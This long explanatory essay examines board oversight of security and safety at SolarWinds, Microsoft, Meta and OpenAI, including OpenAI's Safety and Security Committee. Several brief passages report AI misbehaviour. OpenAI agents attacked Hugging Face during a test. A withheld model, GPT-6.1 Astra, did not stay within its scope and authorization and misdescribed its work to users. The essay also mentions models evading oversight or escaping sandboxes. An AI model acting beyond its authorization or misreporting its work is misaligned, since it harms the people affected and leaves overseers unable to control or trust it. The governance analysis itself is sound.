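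AI companies have more such statements to keep accurate than SolarWinds did, because they publish safety frameworks and reports on individual models that describe how they protect the weights and which tests they ran. A security chief who knows that a promised safeguard isn't working could end up in Brown's position.

### Microsoft: when the problem is above the security chief

In May 2023 a hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government began reading email hosted by Microsoft. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the United States.

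The hackers had a secret key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, the digital passes its systems issue when someone logs in. Other systems trust a token because of its signature, so anyone who holds the key can make tokens that those systems will accept. The key dated from 2016 and should have been retired in March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage. It hadn't finished building a system to replace them automatically, and nothing alerted staff to old keys. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to open the mail of companies and governments.

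The US State Department detected the intrusion, not Microsoft. On June 15, the department's security staff noticed anomalies in access to its mail. The next day they saw alerts from a rule the department had written for a log available only to customers with a more expensive licence. The hackers had already begun downloading the department's emails, and took about 60,000 in all. When the review board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

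Microsoft also misinformed its customers. In September 2023 it published a post saying that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it told the review board that the errors in the post were "not material". It corrected the post in March 2024, after the review board had asked about it repeatedly. Until then, customers had believed that the company knew the cause. The episode is a good argument for outside investigators who can ask follow-up questions.

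The review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It thought each failing might be understandable alone, but that together they pointed to a failure of governance. For example, pausing the key procedure after an outage was a sensible short-term choice that no director would expect to hear about, but the pause was still in force two years later. A company's board can catch such cases if managers keep a register of the risks they have accepted, give each one an owner and an expiry date, and report overdue ones to the directors.

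The review board wanted Microsoft's directors and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, to focus on security culture themselves and publish a plan with specific dates. It said Nadella should hold senior officers accountable for carrying out the plan, and that Microsoft should consider putting security work ahead of new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements. Focusing on the top of the company makes sense, because a CISO can't overrule product managers if the chief executive rewards them for speed.

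### Microsoft's reforms and their state in 2026

Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the review board reported. In May 2024 Nadella told staff that when security conflicted with another priority, they should "do security". The company promised to place deputy CISOs in each product team and to tie part of senior leaders' pay to security goals. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* describes the first progress report, from that September. By then the deputies answered to the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy, and formed a governance council. Senior leaders reviewed progress every week, and the directors received an update every quarter.

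Deputies inside product teams who answer to the CISO address a weakness that Uber had, because they can raise a problem without the product chief's consent. The effect of linking leaders' pay to security is harder to judge. It could make them take security seriously, but it could also tempt them to choose easy goals or report generous figures, and much depends on who checks the results.

By April 2025 the leadership reviews had gone from weekly to every two weeks, while the board's remained quarterly, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). This may only mean that the emergency had passed. The council has kept growing, and in November 2025 Microsoft (2025) added deputy CISO functions for European regulation, internal operations, and partners and suppliers. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having met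 their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now cover 99.97% of user and device combinations, by the company's own measure, and mentions a central risk register. Microsoft sets the objectives and grades itself, and nobody is left to repeat the review board's work because the Trump administration has disbanded the board.

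Microsoft also changed who its CISO reports to. CyberExperts' *Microsoft Shakes Up Cybersecurity Leadership Amid Strategic Shift*, citing an internal memo seen by Business Insider, reported that in June 2025 Tsyganskiy and his team moved from Charlie Bell, the head of the security organisation, to Scott Guthrie, who runs the cloud and AI group. This is the latest reporting line that has become public. In February 2026 Hayete Gallot, who came from Google's cloud business, took over the security organisation from Bell as executive vice president, reporting to Nadella. That organisation sells security products, while the CISO, who is responsible for defending Microsoft itself, appears to be a step further from the chief executive.

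The security writer Tom Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, sees Gallot's appointment as a sign that security is becoming less of a priority. He notes that Nadella praised her sales record and the growth of the security business but didn't mention the importance of keeping Microsoft secure. He thinks the company works hard on security only under government pressure, and that the pressure has gone. Nadella (2026), in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, presented the change as long planned and said that Bell wanted to return to engineering. A memo's wording is weak evidence of what thousands of engineers do. The change in the CISO's reporting line is a better reason for directors to ask questions, because the cloud group has to weigh security against keeping its services running, as Microsoft did when it stopped replacing the keys.

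### The conflict in each reporting line

A security chief who reports to the technology chief or the head of a product group has the advantage of being close to the engineers who have to fix problems. Security staff who sit elsewhere can end up writing reports that nobody acts on. But the security chief's boss is under pressure to launch on time, as in the invented case of the technology chief who wanted to postpone a security test. That pressure would be greatest in the weeks before a release, when testers find many of the problems.

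A security chief who reports to the chief executive has the same standing as the heads of the product groups, and only the chief executive can settle disputes between them. But the chief executive also answers to investors for the company's reputation, and may want to keep a breach quiet for longer than a product manager would. Uber's experience shows that reporting to the chief executive achieves little if the news goes no further. Chief executives also have many subordinates and little time, so a security chief may formally report to the chief executive but rarely meet with them.

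A general counsel isn't responsible for launch dates and knows which incidents the company must report by law. But the job is to limit the company's legal exposure, which often means saying less and putting less in writing. Communications made to obtain legal advice are usually privileged, so outsiders can't demand them. When the review board asked Microsoft whether it would correct its post about the stolen key, the company replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged information. Auditors can have similar trouble seeing security reports that go through lawyers. Uber made the mistake of merging the legal and security roles, so the lawyer working on the breach worked for the security chief instead of checking him.

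A functional reporting line to a board committee avoids most of these conflicts but creates another, because the CISO may use private sessions to defend a poor record or blame the product teams, and few directors can judge a technical argument without help. The committee should also hear from internal audit, and its minutes should record which problems the CISO raised, even if they leave out the technical details.

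### What the research can and can't show

Surveys of who security chiefs report to are hard to interpret. For *The CISO Report* (2025), Splunk, which sells security software, and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 500 security chiefs and 100 directors. Of the security chiefs, 82% said they reported directly to the chief executive, up from 47% in 2023. Companies rarely reorganise that quickly, so part of the rise probably comes from who answered the survey. The report also found that 83% of security chiefs said they attended board meetings at least somewhat often, but this doesn't show how many ever met directors in an executive session.

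Twenty-one percent of the security chiefs said someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem. The figure is self-reported, and it would help to know whether those with a direct line to the board felt less pressure. But if it is even roughly right, the situation that a private session is meant for isn't rare.

Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young (2016), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year between 2005 and 2014. The effect came mainly from young committees and from attacks by outsiders, and it faded as committees became established. Share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company had a committee.

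The study doesn't establish that committees cause breaches. A company that expects attacks, or has just suffered one, has more reason to create a committee, and a committee may lead a company to detect and disclose breaches that others miss. The study could count only reported breaches, so a company that hid one, as Uber did, would look safer than it was. The effect may fade because committees learn with time, or equally because the companies that formed committees early differ from those that formed them late.

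The evidence from banking is more encouraging. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) uses an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies. The index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

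This evidence is more relevant to the CISO's standing because the index measures the risk officer's status as well as whether the job exists, but it is still a correlation. Using the earlier year's score makes it less likely that losses drove the changes in risk management, but cautious directors may both pay a risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. Bank risk can also be measured using daily share prices and decades of loan records. Frontier AI companies are few, their serious failures are rare, and outsiders learn of those failures mostly when the companies choose to disclose them.

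## Meta's privacy committee under a regulator's order

Since April 2020, an order from the FTC, the regulator in the Uber case, has given Meta less freedom than most companies to decide how to organise its board and how much to disclose about its failures. The order requires a board committee for privacy, an outside assessor and regular reports to the government. These are probably the most detailed board rules that a US regulator has imposed on a company that now builds frontier AI models. The order protects personal data and does not cover model safety, but much of the oversight it requires would work for either.

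In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled FTC charges that it had misled users about who could see their data. It agreed to run a privacy programme and to have outsiders assess it. The assessments didn't stop Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, from obtaining the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, as emerged in 2018. The government sued Facebook for breaking the 2012 order, alleging among other things that app developers could still collect data that users had restricted. Facebook settled in July 2019 without admitting or denying the allegations, paid $5 billion and accepted a stricter order for 20 years.

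### The directors on the committee

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires the privacy committee to meet at least four times a year. The committee's members must be independent directors who can understand compliance programmes and privacy policies. A nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, judges whether they qualify. The board can't nominate any director, or appoint or remove a privacy committee member, without the nominating committee's recommendation.

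Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he could ordinarily remove a director who opposed him. The settlement therefore required Facebook to amend its certificate of incorporation. Removing committee members from the board because of their good-faith work on the committee now takes two-thirds of the votes, which the FTC (2019) noted is more than Zuckerberg controls. The same threshold applies if the company gives another reason as a pretext. But the order doesn't stop him from voting against the same director at the next election.

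### What the committee controls

Meta must appoint compliance officers, one of whom is its chief privacy officer for product, to run the privacy programme. The committee approves them, and Meta can dismiss them only if a majority of the committee agrees, so Zuckerberg can't fire them on his own. These powers are part of a functional reporting line, but the order doesn't cover the officers' pay or budget.

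Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. If the risk is material, staff must write a statement listing the safeguards they knew about but didn't adopt, with the reason for each. Because they write it before anyone knows how the decision will turn out, it is harder for Meta to claim afterwards that nobody had thought of a safeguard.

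The committee doesn't decide on these launches. The compliance officers send a quarterly report on the reviews to the chief executive and the assessor, while the committee gets a briefing from management. The directors can remove an officer who let a risky product through, but the order gives them no power to stop the product. The briefing must cover persisting risks as well as new ones, which makes it harder for a problem to drop off the agenda, as security did at SolarWinds when nobody scheduled the follow-up meeting.

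### The assessor, the incident reports and the signatures

Meta chooses the outside assessor, subject to approval by the committee and the government, and only a majority of the committee can have the assessor removed. The first assessment covered six months, and later ones cover two years each. The assessor must look for gaps in the programme, list the documents, samples and interviews behind each finding, and not rely mainly on management's assurances. Meta must give the assessor everything relevant except material it can reasonably claim is legally privileged. The assessor can't use privilege as a reason to withhold its own files from the FTC.

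The committee meets the assessor at least once a quarter, and part of every meeting is an executive session. After each two-year assessment, the executive session must cover "any problems or difficulties with management". The order does not guarantee the compliance officers a private session. It also requires an information security programme but sets no reporting line for the security chief.

If Meta confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days and send updates every 30 days. But the first 30 days start only when Meta confirms the incident, and the definition of an incident doesn't cover Meta's own mistakes.

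Every quarter and every year, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify to the FTC that the programme complies with the order in all material respects, and that they know of no material breach that Meta hasn't corrected or disclosed. A false statement can bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Mondaq's *FTC Unfriends Facebook*. Zuckerberg may rely on certificates from subordinates and on summaries of the reviews, so he could sign a false certification in good faith. But he has to review the summaries first, so he would find it difficult to claim later that nobody had told him about a problem in them.

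### What the assessor found

The assessor, a consulting firm called Protiviti, reported in July 2021 on the six months to April 2021. It found that the main elements of the programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was needed. That September, in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), Facebook stressed the access and cooperation it had given the assessor.

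In May 2023 the FTC used the same report to accuse Meta of failing to establish an effective programme. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* argued that the worst deficiencies and the number of gaps posed substantial risks to the public. It is hard to judge who read the report more fairly, because the published version blacks out almost all the findings. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2023) couldn't tell which gaps the assessor had identified. The report also covered the programme's first six months, when one would expect it to be incomplete.

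The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users in two ways. Facebook had promised in 2018 to stop sending a user's data to apps the user hadn't opened for 90 days, but some of these apps continued to receive it. In Messenger Kids, a chat service for children under 13, coding errors let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents hadn't approved.

These cases reveal little about how well the new structure worked. Facebook had fixed the Messenger Kids errors by July 2019, before the order took effect. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, an engineer discovered the app error on June 16, 2020, and Facebook told the FTC on June 29. Courthouse News reported that Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the 2023 action, published reservations about the coding errors. In *Upholding Our Commitment to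 Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta replied that it had found and fixed the errors itself and reported them voluntarily.

### The dispute over changing the order

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. It also wanted to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied and had no material gaps. The second measure would have given the assessor the power to block a launch, which the committee lacked.

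*FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors Data* (2023) objected that the assessor would become "the master of all new launches". The objection was reasonable, because one material gap anywhere in the programme would have frozen every product, including harmless ones. An assessor who knew this might also hesitate to call a gap material.

Meta argued that only a federal court could change the terms, since a judge had approved the settlement. The judge decided that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's part of the agreement. The appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In November 2026, more than five years after the assessor's first report, a lawyer for Meta was still arguing that the court had exclusive jurisdiction, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight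 Of FTC Settlement* reported.

### The shareholders' suit

Shareholders brought an oversight claim against Zuckerberg and other directors and officers in Delaware in 2018, alleging that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations. Their position was stronger than that of SolarWinds' shareholders because the 2012 order bound Facebook, so the alleged failures were breaches of a legal obligation as well as bad management.

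They also claimed that the directors had agreed to the $5 billion FTC settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The settlement released the company's officers and directors from claims that they had violated the 2012 order. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who voted against it, called this a "legal shield" and could find no other FTC order with a release that broad, according to Kelley Drye, a law firm. This doesn't prove that the directors overpaid to protect him, but they negotiated for the company while its chief executive had a personal interest in the outcome, and before the new privacy committee existed.

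The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to testify, so the court never ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty. Court filings in November put the settlement at $190 million, and a judge approved it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion. Insurers will pay the money to Meta, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors covering conflicts of interest.

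A lawsuit that ends with insurers paying probably does little to frighten directors. The certifications may do more, because the chief executive has to sign them personally.

### Process without better conduct?

The most common criticism of the order is that it created a lot of procedure without changing how Meta treats its users. In a coalition letter after the FTC's 2023 allegations, the privacy group EPIC called the fine and the new constraints ineffective. Meta has also had to pay again. In August 2026 a judge approved its settlement of about $12.2 billion over ten years with 29 states over alleged harms to children and teenagers, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. But most of that case concerned addictive features, which are largely outside the privacy committee's remit, and Meta denied wrongdoing.

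Meta's own legal argument supports the criticism better. The order requires a programme that protects privacy, and then lists the minimum steps. The FTC had complained that the programme wasn't effective. In its reply, Meta (2024) argued that carrying out the listed steps is enough to satisfy the requirement. If Meta is right, it could comply by completing every review and filing every report, even if its users were no better protected.

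The order does seem to have kept the government better informed. Uber settled with the FTC in 2017 without mentioning its second breach, whereas Facebook reported the app error within two weeks of finding it. But this is a single case, and Facebook might have reported the error without the new order. A critical report also isn't evidence that assessments fail, because finding gaps is part of the assessor's job. It is unknown whether users' data became safer, because Meta can't be compared with a version of itself without the order, and the public can't read the assessor's findings.

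### What an AI company could copy

Most of the structure needs no regulator. The board of an AI company could write these rules into a committee's charter:

- The committee gives the security chief a functional reporting line and holds quarterly executive sessions, one with the security chief and one with an outside assessor.
- The assessor lists the evidence for each finding and doesn't rely on managers' assurances.
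- Before a large training run, internal use of a new model or a release, staff record which known safeguards they rejected and why.
- Management reports every unresolved risk again at each meeting until someone fixes it.

The charter could also let the committee block a particular release, which the order doesn't let Meta's committee do. This would be more practical than the FTC's proposed halt on all launches, since the directors could hold back one model without stopping unrelated work. The rules should state their intended result, such as preventing outsiders from copying a model's weights, so that managers can't treat completing the checklist as enough.

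A board that adopts such rules voluntarily can normally rewrite the committee's charter at its next meeting, while Meta can't drop its obligations for 20 years without the consent of the government or a court. The two-thirds rule would be the hardest part for a company to undo after copying it, because it belongs in the certificate of incorporation, which the board can't amend without the shareholders' approval. It would protect directors only if the threshold were higher than the founders' share of the votes.

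Penalties depend on the government. The FTC was able to demand $5 billion because Facebook had broken an earlier order, but an AI company that ignores its own committee charter has mainly broken an internal commitment. A chief executive could certify to the committee each quarter that safeguards are working. An executive who signed a false certificate might be fired, but wouldn't face the sanctions for lying to a regulator. Publishing the certificate would increase the legal risk, since a misleading public statement can lead to a fraud claim, as happened to SolarWinds' security chief.

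The FTC can also demand the assessor's files, interview willing employees and take sworn testimony. Without a regulator, the assessor's report goes to the company, and directors who dislike it can keep it to themselves. A company could reduce this risk by committing in advance to publish a summary of each assessment. Meta's settlement with the states requires public summaries of an independent auditor's reports, but the FTC's order does not.

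## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, but the public terms that describe its powers don't mention any say over who runs safety or security. Meta's privacy committee, by contrast, has a say in who runs the privacy programme but can't stop a product. OpenAI's committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and not to the board of the company that builds the models and would sell shares to the public, where an investor might expect it to sit.

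### The change to an independent committee

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, six months after the board fired Altman and he returned. Altman was one of its first members. A chief executive on a committee can answer questions and order changes on the spot. But this committee existed largely to question launches that Altman wanted, and anyone who briefed it had to raise doubts about his plans in front of him. It also couldn't meet without management unless it excluded one of its own members.

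The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety and security practices. As a result of its recommendations, Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora and had been on the board that fired Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Along with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

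The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. Two years later the document was still not public, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that had opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, asked the company to release it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. It then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and her office described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that operate or hold assets in his state.

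After both had pressed it, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. In late October 2025 Jennings and Bonta declined to object, in return for commitments. Jennings listed hers in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI. On safety, the two sets of terms are nearly the same:

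- The committee oversees the safety and security practices of OpenAI and the companies it controls, in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model or AI system, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair receives everything regularly shared with the company's directors, plus anything else they are told about safety and security.
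- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

Under California's memorandum, the company will also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

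The strongest of these powers is the power to halt a release regardless of the thresholds. Companies write their own thresholds, and an executive can usually answer a worried director by pointing out that the model passed, but these directors can still block the release. Kolter described the power more mildly to the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), saying the committee could "request delays" until the company had taken certain measures. Such a request is presumably hard to refuse, since a contractual right of approval backs it.

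The right to information depends on what the company's board hears. If executives don't tell its directors about an incident, these terms don't entitle Kolter to hear about it either. Neither attorney general obtained a list of events that managers must report to the committee, or a reporting deadline like Boeing's, whose directors were supposed to learn of significant safety incidents within 24 hours.

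A less prominent clause in the California memorandum could make up for some of this. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On its face, the clause would let the Foundation ask for engineers to work for the committee, or for access to the systems where the company keeps its test records.

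The memorandum leaves it a little unclear how firmly its terms bind OpenAI. It ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Under its terms, the committee keeps its power to require safety measures. But the nonprofit must also give Bonta advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority, which suggests that the nonprofit's board could make such changes. Bonta could go to court, but the clause doesn't require his consent.

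Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal, mainly because of the rule that directors must put the mission first on safety.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The committee's independence from the company depends on the nonprofit's, and the two boards overlap almost completely. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also a director of the company. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both boards.

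A director with two seats has to weigh shareholders' interests in most of the company's business but ignore them on safety and security. These are hard to separate in practice. A three-month delay for further testing, for example, is a safety measure that also affects revenue, hiring and the company's position against Anthropic. A director who learned about those effects at one meeting can't forget them at the next. California's memorandum requires yearly training on the two sets of duties, which may help directors notice the conflict.

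The overlap has a practical advantage, though, because directors with two seats know the company's plans and can raise a safety concern wherever it is most useful. A committee made up entirely of outsiders would be freer to object but would know less about those plans.

In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Asked at the time whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

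He was more forthcoming under oath in May 2026, when he testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quoted, the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, its questions or requests for more data before a final review had also led to delays. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

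Kolter's statement about the delays is the best public evidence that the committee does something. It has more weight than a company press release, and it shows that Weissman's criticism was at least incomplete. The committee's strength is harder to judge. OpenAI may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for short delays that mattered little to the company. To tell, one would have to know which models were delayed, for how long and what changed in the meantime, and Kolter didn't say.

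The committee also seems to have little staff support. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation isn't meant to do, but the description was still odd because the Foundation has the power to stop a release.

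### How a decision reaches the committee

Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and measures the results against two thresholds, High and Critical. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

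If tests show that a new model is good at breaking into computer networks, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the kind and level of safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

Everyone involved before a matter reaches the committee works for the company. That is normal for a second line of defense, but it means the committee should hear about every recommendation that executives reject. Executives then know they will have to explain themselves, which gives the advisory group influence even when it is overruled. If executives choose which rejections to mention, the committee will mostly see cases on which everyone agreed. A board can prevent this by requiring in the committee's charter that the advisory group send its recommendation and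 management's answer to the committee at the same time.

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described a fuller process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The process divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, staff keep the model in sandboxes, which are test environments cut off from other systems. During internal deployment, employees use the model while others test whether it behaves as intended and monitor it closely. During external deployment, customers use the model, so it also needs protection against misuse.

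These reviews rely on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long relied on such arguments. In a safety case for internal deployment, for example, a company might claim that a model can't reach the internet from its sandbox, and then list the barriers, the attempts to break them and the results. This suits a committee of part-time directors better than a summary chart does, because a reader can challenge any step and the directors can ask an outside expert to look for the weakest claim.

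In an earlier post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28), OpenAI argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the framework to codify these practices was still in progress.

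The committee's role in the new process is also loosely defined. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions made at each stage, and the committee oversees them. Somebody therefore chooses which decisions get reviewed. If the team that wrote the safety case chooses, senior people might never read the hardest cases.

### Training and internal use

OpenAI has not made clear whether it needs the committee's consent to train a model or use it internally. The attorneys general's terms give the committee oversight of both development and deployment, but the provision on its power to halt refers only to releases. The approval right in California's memorandum is broader. It covers company actions "relating to safety and security", which would seem to include training a model that may be able to attack other computers.

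The details are in an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. The memorandum says only that the approval right should be consistent with practice before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that practice was. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the relevant paragraphs.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, when there was no launch for the committee to block. If the committee's consent is required only for releases, it would have had to rely on its general power to require safety measures, which it could have used only if it knew about the problem.

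In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28. An approval right over safety should cover that kind of decision, but it isn't publicly known whether the committee approved the restart.

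OpenAI's legal promises about internal use are narrower than its voluntary ones. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules. The document covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The voluntary Preparedness Framework goes further on internal use and on work with outside testers. Not For Private Gain sees the newer document as a watered-down version that casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the older one. A more innocent explanation is that lawyers prefer to promise a state only what the law requires. But SB 53 makes a company liable for breaking its published framework, so the choice of document affects which failures could cost OpenAI money. The committee's mandate has no such limit, and the committee could insist on the broader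 commitments even where the state can't enforce them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model that OpenAI withheld

In early September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classified as Critical in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework had no safeguards for that level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it, but the framework had not changed since April 2025. The company announced measures for Astra as it went along, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption and stronger protection of the model's weights, and extra monitoring.

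Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them most. OpenAI could reply that slowing its own training in August and announcing new safeguards before the release was better than following an out-of-date document. Either way, nobody could check Astra against a standard written in advance, so the committee's judgement and its power to demand more than the thresholds require mattered more than usual. Any conditions the committee set for Astra's release have not been made public.

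On September 28 OpenAI said it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off in training, since a model that keeps strictly to its permissions may also give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models.

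Withholding a finished model is expensive, and the decision reflects well on OpenAI's internal process. But it is weak evidence about the committee, which the CBS report doesn't mention. Management may have decided before the committee saw the model, or the committee may have asked the sort of question that Kolter described in court and left management to draw the conclusion. If management decided alone, the first and second lines did their job, but the committee's power to overrule executives wasn't really tested, because they didn't want to release the model.

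### Who informs the committee

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, at the end of July. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and includes OpenAI's denial, in which a spokesperson said that the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story.

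The two accounts differ mostly over the word "disbanded". In both, separate specialists now lead each area of risk. One advantage is that someone who works beside the security engineers will probably understand a cyber risk better than a central reviewer. But dangerous capabilities can combine, as when a model that is good at hacking is also good at improving AI systems, so someone has to put the findings together for the directors.

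At OpenAI that person appears to be Jain. As head of safety systems, Jain is also responsible for much of the work being assessed, and gave the company's public explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The assessments aren't necessarily biased, but a committee that sees only Jain's summary relies on one manager to evaluate their own department's work. The committee could also ask for each specialist's written assessment and occasionally meet the specialists without Jain.

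Less is public about the security chief. Neither attorney general's terms mention the post, and it isn't public whom OpenAI's CISO reports to, whether the committee approves the CISO's pay or removal, or whether the two ever meet in executive session. The Decoder reported only that senior management briefs the committee. Kolter has a good reason to keep the committee's proceedings confidential, since its minutes probably describe weaknesses that an intruder could use. But publishing the CISO's reporting line would not help an attacker, and it would let the public see whether the directors can hear bad news about security from the person who knows it best.

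### Paul Christiano joins

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee who researches AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He didn't think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

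Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member, after Kolter, who can critique a technical argument without help. He had also published his opinion that the company is not doing enough, which is unusual for a company's overseer and makes it less plausible that Altman chose him for being friendly. By Christiano's own standard, though, his presence proves little, because outsiders cannot verify the committee's behaviour.

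Under the restructuring terms, the Foundation needed at least one director besides Kolter who wasn't also on the company's board by late October 2026. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Christiano appears to meet the requirement, since he mentioned only the nonprofit board. If the committee's other members have stayed the same, three of its five members are still directors of the company.

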